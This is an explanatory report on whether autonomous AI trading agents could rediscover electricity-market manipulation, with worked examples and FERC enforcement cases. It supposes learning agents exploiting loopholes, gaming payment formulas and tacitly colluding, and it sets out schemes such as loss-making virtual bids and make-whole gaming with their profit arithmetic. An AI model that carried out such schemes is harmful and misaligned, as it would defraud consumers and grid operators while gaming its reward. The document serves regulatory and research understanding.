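# Could autonomous trading agents rediscover electricity market manipulation?

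## How electricity markets work and what counts as manipulation

Wholesale electricity markets are auctions in which power plants sell to utilities and other companies that supply homes and businesses. Many countries have opened their power industries to this kind of competition since the 1990s. Some sellers and traders have profited by distorting the auctions, which regulators call manipulation. For instance, some have collected payments for relieving congestion they had created themselves, or lost money on purpose in one market to gain more in another. The best-known offender is Enron, the energy company that exploited California's market in 2000 and 2001.

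People devised those schemes, but software can now choose bids with little or no human involvement, and its designers may make profit its only goal. Whether such software would arrive at the same schemes depends on how power prices form and how the software learns. The law partly determines whether the result would count as manipulation.

### How an auction sets the price

In many parts of the United States, non-profit grid operators run the auctions, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the operators. Their basic method is to accept the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones, until supply meets demand. To illustrate the consequences, this section uses a small invented grid with two points, North and South, one power line between them, and four plants.

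| Plant | Location | Capacity (megawatts) | Cost (dollars per megawatt-hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | North | 300 | 20 |
| B | North | 300 | 30 |
| C | South | 200 | 50 |
| D | South | 200 | 80 |

Customers use 100 megawatts in the North and 400 in the South. If every plant offers its power at cost and the line has ample capacity, the operator takes all 300 megawatts from A and 200 from B. One more megawatt-hour would come from B and cost $30, so the price is $30, and every accepted plant receives it, including A.

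A receives $30 for power that costs $20 because every plant is paid the same price, and this uniform price makes honest offers sensible. A plant too small to affect the price should offer at cost, because it then runs exactly when the price covers its cost. A higher offer would only risk losing the sale. Offering at cost is called competitive bidding, and in real markets it produces a recognizable ranking of plants. In New York, according to FERC's *Energy Primer* (2024), the operator calls on wind first, then hydroelectric and nuclear plants, and then plants that burn coal, gas and oil.

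Most US operators run this auction twice. The day-ahead market schedules power for each hour of the next day, since some plants need hours to start or have to arrange fuel. The real-time market runs close to delivery and settles deviations from that schedule. Suppose C sold 150 megawatts for one hour in the day-ahead market at $50 but, because of a fault, could produce only 140. D supplies the missing 10 megawatts, which sets the real-time price at $80. C keeps its $7,500 but has to buy back the 10 megawatt-hours it didn't produce for $800. The day-ahead schedule is therefore a financial commitment, and someone can profit when the two prices differ.

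### Congestion and redispatch

Now suppose the line can carry at most 250 megawatts. The cheapest schedule would send 400 megawatts south, so the line fills up, or becomes congested. The operator can take only 350 megawatts from the northern plants, 100 for local customers and 250 for export. The remaining 150 megawatts for the South have to come from C. An extra megawatt-hour in the North would still come from B at $30, while one in the South would come from C at $50. These are the two locational marginal prices. In a real grid, they also include a small amount for energy lost in the power lines.

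Southern customers pay $20,000 for the hour and northern customers pay $3,000. The plants receive $18,000. The operator collects the remaining $5,000, which is the $20 price difference times the 250 megawatts on the line. Much market manipulation is an attempt to capture or increase that money.

Most European markets instead set one price for a whole zone, often a country, and the auction ignores the lines inside the zone. If North and South form one zone, A and B sell everything at $30, as in the first result, but the line cannot carry that schedule. After the market closes, the operator has to correct the schedule through redispatch, which here means telling B to produce 150 megawatts less and C to produce 150 more. If the operator pays C its cost of $50 and B hands back the $30 it saves on fuel, redispatch costs $3,000. The plants end up running exactly as they would under locational prices,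 at the same total cost.

Redispatch becomes open to gaming when plants can set their own prices for it. B would break even by paying back $30 per megawatt-hour. It could offer to pay back only $21, just above the $20 that A saves by not running, and the operator would still choose B. B would then keep $9 on each of 150 megawatt-hours that it never generates, or $1,350 an hour. A northern plant that expects such payments has a reason to get itself scheduled even when its owner does not want to run it. A southern plant has a reason to stay out of the first auction, so that the operator must call on it later at a higher price. This kind of bidding, called increase-decrease gaming, worsens expected congestion in the first market in order to collect payment for relieving it in the second.

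### Virtual bids, transmission rights and make-whole payments

Markets with locational prices have some distinct products that matter for manipulation. One is the virtual bid, a financial purchase or sale in the day-ahead market that the operator reverses at the real-time price. A trader who buys 10 virtual megawatt-hours in the South at $50 each earns $100 if the real-time price is $60, without owning a plant or serving a customer. Such trades can be useful because they bring the day-ahead and real-time prices closer together when one is too high or too low.

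A financial transmission right pays its holder the difference in day-ahead prices between two points on the grid. In the example, a right to 200 megawatts from North to South pays $4,000 an hour out of the $5,000 that the operator collects. A southern utility that buys cheap northern power can hold such a right as insurance against congestion, but traders with no electricity to move can hold one too.

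A make-whole payment covers the shortfall when a plant's market revenue is less than its accepted costs. If C spends $3,000 on starting up and then earns only enough to cover its fuel, the operator pays it the $3,000. Otherwise, C would be better off not starting. These payments are vulnerable to manipulation because they depend on what the plant puts in its offer.

Virtual bids and transmission rights are each fairly harmless alone, but traders can combine them in a scheme that regulators have prosecuted several times. Suppose a trader holds the 200-megawatt right and also buys 60 virtual megawatts in the South. C has only 50 megawatts to spare, so the day-ahead auction has to buy from D as well, and the southern price rises from $50 to $80. Actual demand has not changed, so the real-time price stays at $50. The trader loses $30 on each virtual megawatt-hour, or $1,800. But the price difference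 between North and South has grown from $20 to $50, so the right pays $6,000 more than before, and the trader gains $4,200 overall. Southern customers who bought their power a day ahead have paid an extra $12,000.

In FERC's terms, the virtual purchase is the trigger, the day-ahead price is the target, and the transmission right is the "benefiting position".

### Market power, manipulation and collusion

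Plants can also raise prices directly. When the line is full, C can offer at $79 instead of $50, and the operator will still accept the offer because the alternative is D at $80. The southern price rises to $79, and C earns an extra $4,350 an hour.

Market power is the ability to move the price profitably. C has some market power even though D could replace it. If D were closed for repairs, C would be a pivotal supplier, meaning that the operator could not meet demand without C's capacity. Little except a price cap would then limit how high C could set its offer.

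C deceived nobody by asking for $79, and using market power is not always unlawful. US regulators try to deal with much of the problem beforehand by requiring sellers to get permission to charge market prices. FERC grants it to companies that show they lack market power or have adequately mitigated it. It typically checks whether the seller is pivotal and what share of the area's generation it has.

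The line between using market power and manipulation is not sharp, though. FERC also lists withholding as a form of manipulation. Withholding can be physical, as when an owner shuts a plant at peak demand on the pretext of maintenance. It can also be economic, as when the owner prices a plant's power too high for the operator to select it, and the resulting shortage benefits the owner's other plants or financial positions. An agent that learns to bid high has learned to use market power, but that alone does not show that it has learned to manipulate.

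In the United States, the additional element is fraud. The United States Code's *Prohibition of energy market manipulation* (2015) bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in wholesale power and leaves the details to FERC. FERC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), applies to "any entity", which covers both companies and individuals. It forbids "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", untrue statements of material fact, omissions that make a statement misleading, and any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any entity".

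Fraud here covers more than lying. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006), the order that adopted the rule, defines it to include any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". A violation requires scienter, meaning that the offender acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so negligence is not enough. FERC does not have to prove that anybody relied on the deception or lost money by it.

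So the same trades can be lawful or unlawful, depending on the trader's purpose. If the trader with the transmission right bought 60 virtual megawatts because the forecast was for a hot afternoon and a real-time price of $100, the purchase was an ordinary bet, regardless of its effect on the day-ahead price, but if the aim was to raise the value of the right, it was manipulation. Having a legitimate motive as well is little defense, since FERC and the courts have found that a wrongful primary purpose is enough. For an investigator, establishing the purpose of a program is a hard problem of proof.

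Compliance with the market's own rules is a partial defence. FERC presumes that an action is not a violation if Commission-approved rules explicitly contemplate it. But it also prosecutes what it calls gaming, which includes taking unfair advantage of market rules in a deceptive way. If an agent that searches for profit finds anything, it will find loopholes, which are actions that the rules allow but their writers did not contemplate.

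The European definition puts less weight on state of mind. *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), usually known as REMIT, counts a transaction, an order or any other behaviour as manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. Behaviour that secures a price "at an artificial level" also counts, unless the person responsible can show legitimate reasons and conformity with accepted market practice. So does using a fictitious device or other deception that sends misleading signals. None of these clauses mentions intention, but REMIT does require it for attempted manipulation, which may not have produced a misleading signal or an artificial price.

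This difference could matter for software. An American regulator who sees the virtual purchase has to show that someone had a culpable state of mind, while a European regulator could start with the $80 price and leave the trader to justify it. The hard part is then deciding what makes a price artificial. The preamble to the European Union's *REMIT Regulation* refers to prices "not justified by market forces of supply and demand", and includes the capacity actually available among those forces. On that reading, keeping a working plant off the market can produce an artificial price even if nobody makes a false statement.

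In 2024, the European Union added rules on algorithmic trading to REMIT. They define it as trading in which an algorithm sets order parameters, such as price, quantity or timing, with little or no human intervention. Companies that trade this way must notify the authorities and have controls to ensure their systems comply with REMIT. The regulation still attributes manipulation to a company or to people who take part in its decisions, so a company cannot shift the blame to its program.

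Collusion is mostly a matter for competition law. If the owners of C and D agree to ask for $150 each, they have formed a cartel. FERC treats collusion as manipulation when its purpose is to manipulate the market, and REMIT refers to "persons acting in collaboration" to fix an artificial price. Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by responding to one another without making an agreement, is harder to police. C's owner may ask for $150 because it has seen that D's owner does the same and that every cut provokes a price war. Competition law can generally do little about this because it prohibits the agreement rather than the high price.

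### How the agents learn

In *Markets and Pricing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, Ferris asks, ["If every participant optimizes their profit, then what will happen?"] Ferris's answer is a non-cooperative game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

In the game that Ferris (2026) describes, a company can try to calculate its best bid from a model of the grid and rival companies, or let a program find the bid by trial and error.

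A reinforcement-learning agent is a program of the latter kind. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 150 works on such agents in bidding and grid operation, and sets out the standard framework. At each step the agent observes a state, for example the demand forecast and yesterday's prices, and chooses an action, such as an offer price. The market clears, the agent receives a reward, and a new state follows. The goal is to find the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that earns the highest total reward over time. Many of these agents need no model of the grid or of their rivals, because they can learn from the rewards their actions earn.

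Take an agent that bids for C, with profit as its reward, while the other plants offer at cost. It may ask for any whole number of dollars from $50 to $150. At $50 it earns nothing beyond its costs. At $79 it earns $4,350 an hour, and at $90 it earns nothing at all, because the operator turns to D. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in state s and corrects it after every step:

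Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, trying $79 once raises the estimate for that action to 435. Further trials raise it more, and the agent comes to prefer $79 without any concept of market power.

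However, the agent has to try $79 first. An agent that always repeats its best action so far can get stuck on a poor one, so designers make it explore, often by having it act at random some of the time. How much it explores limits what it can find. In the scheme with the transmission right, a virtual purchase of 10 or 40 megawatts doesn't change the price and earns nothing. The profit appears only above 50 megawatts, so an agent that tried only small purchases would never find it.

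The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The agent maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, so if γ is zero, only the present hour counts. Suppose that C and D tacitly collude by both asking for $150 and splitting the southern sales of 150 megawatts evenly, which gives C $7,500 an hour. By asking for $149, C could take all the sales and earn $14,850 for one hour. If D then asked for its cost of $80 in every later hour, C would earn $4,350 an hour from then on. With later rewards discounted, C does at least as well by staying at $150 only if γ is at least 0.7. A designer who picks γ for technical reasons may therefore determine, without noticing, whether a high price can last.

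Zhu and colleagues recommend training the bidding agents without communication between them, partly to "mitigate potential collusions". That would remove one route to an agreement, but it would not prevent tacit collusion, which by definition needs no communication beyond the prices that everyone sees.

A language-model agent is instead built on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. The developer describes the market to it in words and numbers, and the model writes out its bid, often after some reasoning. It does not need thousands of trials. In ordinary use its rewards do not change the model itself, although the description it receives for the next round can include past results. Its training text may well include textbooks on auctions, news reports about Enron and the orders in which FERC explains, step by step, how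 a scheme made money. Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which combines the two designs.

### What would count as rediscovery

Rediscovery means that an agent arrives at a documented scheme by pursuing profit, without anyone showing it the scheme. An experiment can demonstrate this only if profit is the agent's sole reward, because an agent given a bonus for high prices or congestion would just be doing what the designer asked.

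The designer must also not show the agent the scheme or build it into the set of actions. Training the agent on records of traders who manipulated the market would show it the scheme, and including an action labelled "congest the line" would build the scheme in. Most real designs give the agent more freedom than that, but not complete freedom. C's agent chose from a menu of offer prices. Economic withholding is little more than picking a high price from such a menu, so finding it is a modest achievement. It would be a much greater achievement for an agent that can buy and sell at any point of the grid to work out for itself that a losing purchase in the South increases the payout from a transmission right.

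Finally, the behaviour has to match the documented mechanism. High profits or high prices are not enough, because scarcity and plain market power also produce them. Evidence of the virtual-bid scheme would be repeated purchases that lose money on their own but raise the payout of the agent's right. The most convincing check is to take the right away and let the agent learn again. If the losing purchases stop, the right was the reason for them. Otherwise, the agent was probably just trading badly.

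These criteria concern what the agent does and why that is profitable. They deliberately exclude intent, so an agent could meet all of them in a case where a court would find no fraud.

A language-model agent might also recall a scheme from its training text and reproduce it. The model may have read about the scheme many times, so the requirement that nobody has shown it the scheme is very hard to meet. This problem does not arise for a reinforcement-learning agent that starts from random behaviour, because it has nothing to recall. To test for recall, researchers can rename the products, or invent a market whose loophole appears in no publication, and see whether the model still finds the loophole. Renaming is the weaker test, since a capable model may recognize a transmission right under any name.

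Whether the agent discovered the scheme or remembered it makes no difference to customers who pay the inflated price, but it matters a great deal for predicting which schemes agents could use and how soon. Recall would let any capable model use the known schemes from the first day of trading, while an agent that can rediscover them might also find schemes that no regulator has yet described.

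## Enforcement cases: congestion games and false arbitrage

Regulators have explained many manipulation schemes in enough detail for someone else to repeat the trades. An agent's behaviour counts as rediscovery only if it matches one of these schemes. Many of the schemes are congestion games, in which a company collects money for relieving congestion that it caused or that never existed. Others are false arbitrage, in which the trades look like ordinary bets on a price difference but the profit comes from another source.

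### Death Star and Load Shift

In 2000, the California Power Exchange held the state's day-ahead power auction, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran the grid and the real-time market. Companies told CAISO in advance how much power they would send over which lines. If these schedules overloaded a line, CAISO charged the companies using it in the crowded direction and paid companies that scheduled power the other way, because an opposite flow frees up room. The weakness was that CAISO did not take the payment back if the power never moved.

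Enron's Death Star strategy used a circular schedule to collect congestion payments. According to FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), Enron scheduled power against the congestion and then back to its starting point over lines that CAISO did not control. The schedule involved no generation or consumption. CAISO could not see the lines that completed the loop, so it paid Enron for relieving the congestion.

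The sums were small by the standards of the crisis. In its *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), CAISO looked for matching pairs of import and export schedules and found about $2.8 million in such payments to Enron between 1998 and 2001. Less than $500,000 of that was on the routes in Enron's own account of Death Star. The total for all companies was $14.4 million, and Coral Power received more than Enron did. These figures show only the rough scale, because CAISO could not tell which schedules had carried real power. It issued new results three months later in an *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report on Analysis of Trading and Scheduling* (2003).

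Enron also had cruder versions that needed no loop. In one, it scheduled an export against the congestion, collected the payment and then canceled the export. Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000, after which CAISO banned the practice. In another, it scheduled power over a line that was out of service, knowing that CAISO would have to cancel the schedule but not the payment. CAISO had proposed in 1999 to make its software reject such schedules, but the Power Exchange objected because the change would have conflicted with its own software.

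In the Load Shift strategy, Enron tried to create congestion. It had bought the rights to 1,000 of the 1,621 megawatts of north-to-south capacity on Path 26, one of the two main links between northern and southern California. The rights had cost $3.6 million and, much like financial transmission rights, paid out when the path was congested. Enron then overstated its customers' demand in the south and understated it in the north by the same amount. If that amount was 100 megawatts, its schedule called for 100 megawatts more on Path 26 than its customers needed.

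Load Shift mostly failed, even though the rights brought in about $33 million in July and August 2000 alone. CAISO calculated that 98 percent of Enron's revenue from the path came in hours when the line would have been congested even if Enron had scheduled nothing. The strategy as Enron described it could have caused the congestion in only 21 hours, worth $181,000. Enron may also have pushed up the price in hours that were already congested, but CAISO put that gain at no more than $1.4 million to $3.2 million, depending on the method. The state's big utilities were understating their own demand, which congested the path anyway, and their bids usually set the price of relieving the congestion.

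Anyone who judged Load Shift by Enron's income would have wrongly concluded that it worked. A learning agent could make the same mistake and keep submitting false schedules that contributed almost nothing to its reward.

### Increase-decrease gaming

Enron's congestion strategies depended on fictitious schedules. Increase-decrease gaming doesn't, because the plants are real and could deliver what they sell.

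In a hypothetical market, several southern plants with costs of about $50 per megawatt-hour set a single day-ahead price of $50, and the line from North to South is just full. A northern plant has costs of $55, so the auction would reject an honest offer. Its owner expects the operator to need to reduce the flow on the line later, and offers 100 megawatts at $20. The auction accepts the offer and pays the $50 price, or $5,000 for the hour.

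The operator now finds that the North has sold 100 megawatts more than the line can carry, and asks northern plants what they would pay to be excused from producing. The owner offers $20 per megawatt-hour. If the other northern plants have costs below $20, none of them offers more, so the operator cuts this plant's output. The owner pays back $2,000 and keeps $3,000. Because the plant burned no fuel, that is a profit of $30 per megawatt-hour sold.

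Without the game, a southern plant would have sold those 100 megawatt-hours in the first auction. Instead, the operator has to call on that plant afterwards and pay it $5,000, while receiving the $2,000 from the North. The same plants run in both cases, but customers pay the $3,000 difference through their grid charges.

The owner takes a risk, because if the operator needs no relief, the plant has to produce at a cost of $55 what it sold for $50. But the owner gains $30 when the operator cuts the plant and loses only $5 when it doesn't, so the game is profitable on average as long as the operator cuts the plant more than one time in seven.

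Southern plants can also profit from the congestion by asking too much to sell in the day-ahead auction. A plant with costs of $40 per megawatt-hour could sell at the day-ahead price and earn $10. If its owner expects the operator to pay $80 for extra southern power later, the owner can ask for $80 in the day-ahead auction, fail to sell, and earn $40 when the operator calls on the plant. Northern plants sell more in its place, which makes the overload larger. Neither the northern nor the southern owner has to move the day-ahead price, and both only need to forecast congestion fairly well.

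European countries have often avoided the problem by making redispatch compulsory. Hirth and Schlecht explain in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* that the law obliged plants to take part and the operator reimbursed their costs. Hertie School's *Study*, a summary of their work, gives California as a precedent for the game, because its original market had two large zones and CAISO took bids to relieve congestion inside them. Such gaming has usually led to a change in market design or regulatory intervention.

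### Ricochet, Fat Boy and Get Shorty

Arbitrage, which means buying something where or when it is cheap and selling it where or when it is expensive, is a normal part of trading. Many companies in California said this was all they had been doing.

In Ricochet, a trader bought power in the day-ahead auction, exported it to a partner outside California for a fee, and then brought it back to sell to CAISO at the last minute. The strategy exploited a gap in the price cap, which applied to the real-time market but not to the extra power CAISO bought outside that market when supply ran short. CAISO would pay almost anything for this power to avoid blackouts. FERC's staff accepted that buying a day ahead and selling in real time is a legitimate bet, but they objected to waiting until CAISO couldn't refuse, which they called an exercise of market power. Ten companies and public agencies may have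 made close to $10 million this way in the first week of December 2000.

Fat Boy relied on a rule that every company's day-ahead schedule had to include as much demand as supply. Enron had more power than its customers needed, so it scheduled false demand to match. The next day that demand did not appear, so Enron's extra power reached the grid as a surplus, and CAISO paid the real-time price for it. In 2000 Enron routinely overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 megawatts.

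Overstating demand didn't always pay. On May 20 and 21, 2000, real-time prices hit their cap of $750 while day-ahead prices were only $40 to $50. Enron and Powerex, a Canadian company, responded on May 22 by overstating demand by 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts. They did the same on May 23, but by then the real-time price had dropped to around $200 and the day-ahead price had risen to $300 to $500. They would have earned more by selling honestly in the day-ahead market, and they stopped for a while.

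Fat Boy was partly a reaction to the big utilities' practice of buying less power a day ahead than they expected to need. For one hour of August 26, 2000, Pacific Gas and Electric expected to need 9,060 megawatts but would buy all of it a day ahead only if the price was $75 or less. The price was $249, so the utility bought 3,813 megawatts and left the rest to the real-time market, where the price was capped. CAISO's analysts thought Fat Boy harmless or even helpful, since Enron's hidden surplus filled some of this gap. Another seller, Reliant, said CAISO even created an artificial customer for it so that its schedule would balance. FERC's staff agreed that Fat Boy did not set the real-time price, but still counted it as gaming because it depended on false information.

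In Get Shorty, Enron sold reserve capacity, which plants hold ready for emergencies, and bought it back at a lower price shortly before delivery. CAISO's rules permitted the buy-back but required the seller to name the generating unit that would provide the reserve, and Enron named units when it had no capacity available. CAISO calculated that sellers gained almost $60 million from buying back reserves up to May 2002, including $5 million for Enron. It could not tell how much of that capacity had never been available.

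FERC's staff concluded that the strategies violated the California market's own rules against gaming, and recommended proceedings to recover the profits. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud.

### Losing money in one market to gain in another

In 2005, after the Enron affair, Congress gave FERC much broader powers against manipulation. Several of FERC's biggest cases since then have involved companies that deliberately traded at a loss.

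Suppose a trader again holds a transmission right from North to South, this time for 500 megawatts. Buying 50 virtual megawatts in the South raises the day-ahead price there by $3. If the real-time price does not change, the trader loses $150 an hour on the purchase but collects $1,500 more from the right, for a net profit of $1,350 an hour.

If q is the size of the purchase, R the size of the right and Δ the change in price, the profit is Δ × (R − q). The trade is therefore profitable whenever the right is larger than the purchase. If each extra megawatt raises the price by k, then Δ = kq and the profit is kq(R − q), which is highest when q is half of R. With the numbers above, k is $0.06 and the best purchase is 250 megawatts. Each hour, this purchase loses $3,750 and adds $7,500 to the value of the right.

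A bigger right thus justifies bigger losses. *Using Virtual Bids to Manipulate the Value of Financial Transmission Rights* (Ledgerwood, 2012) applies this point to the trading company Constellation Energy Commodities Group. Constellation mostly used swaps, contracts whose value depended on the average day-ahead price over a month. It held up to 12,274 megawatts of these swaps in one New York zone.

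According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2012), Constellation's other trades followed its swap positions for 16 months in 2007 and 2008. When a higher price would help those positions, its traders bought virtual power in the zone or scheduled exports out of it. When a lower price would help, they did the opposite. These trades routinely lost money. They made up 24 to 79 percent of all virtual trading in the same New York zone during the peak hours when the traders were active.

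Constellation told New York's grid operator that it was trading on supply and demand, and did not mention the swaps. The operator found that the trades had driven day-ahead and real-time prices apart, which it called "the opposite of what should happen when virtual trading works properly", according to elEconomista's *FERC settlement with Constellation largest since 2005*. Constellation paid a $135 million penalty and gave up $110 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying a violation.

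Louis Dreyfus Energy Services settled a smaller case in 2014. FERC's investigators had concluded that one of its traders used virtual trades at a single point in North Dakota to raise the value of transmission rights nearby. The company paid about $7 million in penalties and repaid profits.

Barclays' traders targeted a price index instead of an auction price. The bank held swaps that paid according to a daily index at four trading points in the western United States. The index was the volume-weighted average price of that day's fixed-price trades. As FERC explained in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2013), when the swaps would gain from a higher index, the traders agreed to deliver power all month at the index price. Barclays could not supply this power itself, so they had to buy it every day, and their buying pushed the index up. When the swaps would gain from a lower index, they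 did the reverse.

For example, if other companies trade 900 megawatt-hours at $50 and Barclays buys 300 at $54, the index is $51. Barclays loses $900 by delivering its 300 megawatt-hours at the index price, but on a swap covering 5,000 megawatt-hours it receives $5,000 more than it would have with an index of $50.

FERC found that Barclays did this from November 2006 to December 2008. Its evidence was unusually direct and included messages in which the traders wrote of "trying to drive price". FERC ordered Barclays to pay a $435 million penalty and give up $34.9 million in profits, and fined four traders a total of $18 million. The bank fought the case in federal court and settled in 2017 for $105 million.

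### Rebates and make-whole payments

Some traders could profit without moving any price, because a payment formula rewarded trades that were worthless in themselves. PJM, which runs the grid from Illinois to North Carolina, had a virtual product whose buyer paid the day-ahead price difference between two points and received the real-time difference. At the time, buyers had to reserve transmission capacity for each trade. PJM was also distributing the surplus from its charges for power lost in the lines among everyone who had paid for transmission, so every trade earned a rebate.

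In the summer of 2010, Houlian Chen placed these trades in pairs for Powhatan Energy Fund and for two companies Chen owned. One trade ran from point A to point B and the other, of equal size, ran from B to A, so one lost exactly what the other gained, whatever prices did. Each trade also earned a rebate, so the pair made a profit as long as the rebate per megawatt-hour exceeded the cost of trading. The money came from PJM's other transmission customers, who received smaller shares of the surplus.

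In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015), FERC demanded that Chen and the companies give up $4.7 million in profits and pay $29.8 million in penalties. According to Mondaq's *Powhatan Update*, Chen and the two companies later settled by giving up profits without paying a penalty, which left Powhatan as the only defendant.

Another firm, City Power Marketing, traded in the same way that July. FERC's *Show Cause Orders*, a table of contested cases, lists penalties of $15 million against the firm and its owner for sham trades and false statements under oath. FERC also settled with a third firm, Oceanside Power, over trades in this product. Several firms used the same trick, so it was probably not hard to discover, although they may have learned it from one another.

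JP Morgan's scheme was much more elaborate. The bank controlled old gas-fired plants in southern California that mostly stood idle because they cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35. CAISO guaranteed that any plant it scheduled a day ahead would recover at least its asking price for running at minimum level. That asking price could be up to twice the plant's estimated cost.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes JP Morgan's first strategy. JP Morgan asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour for one unit's minimum output, twice the cost. For all output above the minimum it bid minus $30, in effect offering to pay CAISO to take the power. The combined cost was low enough that CAISO's software scheduled the plant. In the real-time market, JP Morgan then bid slightly above the market price, so CAISO turned the plant down to its minimum. JP Morgan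 never had to supply the power it had offered at minus $30, and CAISO owed it a make-whole payment for the expensive minimum output.

On September 22, 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. CAISO paid it $159,987 to make it whole, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. Over seven months, the strategy made $27 million from two units that had lost money earlier in the year. In October 2010, staff showed executives a projection that the strategy would make $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profits through 2018 if the bank used it at all its Californian plants.

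JP Morgan tried 12 strategies in California and the Midwest. In one, it bid minus $30 for the last hours of the evening, and the software scheduled the plants at high output. The next day it bid $999 for the hours after midnight. Large plants cannot stop at once, so CAISO had to pay $999 for the power they produced while slowing down, when the market price was about $12. Another strategy would have brought in $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if an operator in the Midwest had not intervened manually. A third lost $139,000 in a day because the Midwestern software did not award the make-whole payments that the bank was counting on.

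The JP Morgan case most resembles what a reinforcement-learning agent does. FERC's investigators found that the bank tested its strategies, studied the operators' daily reports to see how the software responded, and could usually predict what it would receive. An agent would get similar feedback as its reward. However, the bank's staff could read the market rules and had a fair idea of which bids would be profitable, so they did not start from random bids.

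JP Morgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation. It paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), FERC also allowed CAISO to recalculate past make-whole payments with a corrected formula, and CAISO expected to recover $52 million from power sellers as a result.

### Baseline inflation

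Demand-response programmes pay customers to use less power than usual when supply is tight. Meters cannot measure power that a customer did not use, so the operator compares actual consumption with a baseline, typically the customer's average consumption on earlier days. A customer can therefore get paid either by cutting consumption or by inflating the baseline.

Rumford Paper's mill in Maine normally generated much of its own electricity. FERC's investigators concluded that in 2007 the company generated less and bought more from the grid during the few days when New England's grid operator was measuring its baseline. For example, a mill that uses 50 megawatts and generates 40 normally buys 10. If it generates only 20 during the measurement, it buys 30, which becomes its baseline. When it goes back to normal, it appears to have cut its demand by 20 megawatts, although its machines are running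 as before.

The false baseline could last for months because the operator calculated it without the days on which a customer had sold a reduction. If a mill offered a reduction every day, the operator had no new data with which to correct the baseline. Rumford settled in 2013, paying a $10 million penalty and returning about $2.8 million in profits. FERC also penalized a second Maine paper mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, and an energy consultancy that had advised Rumford.

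### The defence that the rules allowed it

Defendants usually answered that they had followed the published rules. Companies that bought power in California and sold it elsewhere at a higher price pointed out that nobody had prohibited exports. FERC's staff largely agreed, describing such exports as rational for the individual company, blaming mismatched market rules, and recommending no proceedings over them. Powhatan and Chen argued that their trades fell within a "loophole" in PJM's rules and that they had made no false statements and hidden nothing. Outside lawyers also had some sympathy with JP Morgan. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* observed that the bank's bids appeared consistent with CAISO's rules and that the formulas it took advantage of were entirely objective.

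FERC rejected Powhatan's version of the defence, repeating a principle from its decisions on the Maine paper mills: "An entity need not violate a tariff, rule or regulation to commit fraud." Many of its major cases, including Constellation, Barclays and Rumford, have at least partly concerned conduct that no specific rule prohibited. FERC argues that nobody can list every possible fraud in advance, and that a regulator that had to do so could only pursue "last year's misconduct".

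FERC also interprets deception broadly. PJM received Powhatan's two offsetting trades as separate bids that each looked like an ordinary bet on prices, and FERC held that this concealed their purpose. It added that trades arranged to cancel each other out are wash trades, which it had long treated as fraudulent. FERC said JP Morgan's bids "falsely appeared economic" to the operators' software, so on this view a company can commit fraud by misleading a program. Barclays argued that its trades had a legitimate business purpose, but FERC rejected that on the facts and said that even a genuine purpose would be only one factor in judging intent, as Akin Gump's *FERC Directs Barclays To Pay $435 Million in Civil Penalties* (2013) notes.

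The best objection to all this is that it leaves traders unsure what is allowed. National Law Review's *FERC Finds Manipulation Violations by Company and Trader that Complied with Tariff* (2015) complains in its full headline that the traders' offence was a failure to "Further Market Design Goals". A company can look up a rule but has to infer its purpose. The objection is weaker for trades designed to lose money or cancel out, because it is hard to see what honest aim they could have. It is stronger for increase-decrease gaming, where a plant owner simply responds to the price it expects later.

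The courts have mostly sided with FERC, but they have not had to weigh much evidence. A company that refuses to pay a penalty is entitled to have a federal court consider the case afresh, and the defendants in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC et al* (2017) fought over what that meant. Federal judges refused to dismiss FERC's cases against Barclays in 2015 and City Power in 2016. They accepted that trades could be fraudulent even if they took place openly and no rule prohibited them. Both defendants settled before trial. Barclays paid less than a quarter of what FERC first demanded, so the penalties FERC first demands are a poor guide to what it could have proved.

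### The schemes nobody caught

Enforcement records contain only the schemes that somebody noticed, and traders have worked hard to hide them. One Enron employee warned colleagues to keep a profitable route through Nevada from competitors: "We do not want anybody else to know about the path." FERC's staff had Enron memos explaining the strategies and still found no reliable way to identify which transactions had used them. If investigators could not count the schemes they understood, nobody can tell from the records how many others there were or how much they earned.

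The known cases are probably not typical. Constellation lost money for months on trades that dominated a zone, Barclays' traders discussed their aims in writing, and JP Morgan collected payments far above market prices. A scheme with small, irregular profits and no obvious losing trade would have given investigators much less evidence.

The cases are also weak evidence of how easy the schemes were to find. FERC's staff believed that most of the utilities it regulated in the West had used at least some of Enron's strategies, but many had done so as Enron's partners, sometimes with written instructions. The records also omit traders who looked for a loophole and failed. All the schemes depended on particular market rules, and FERC's staff thought that manipulation in California could not have succeeded without the market's flaws. Operators have since closed several of these loopholes, so an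 agent that never finds Death Star in a modern market may have missed it only because it no longer works there.

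## Enforcement cases: withholding and coordinated pricing

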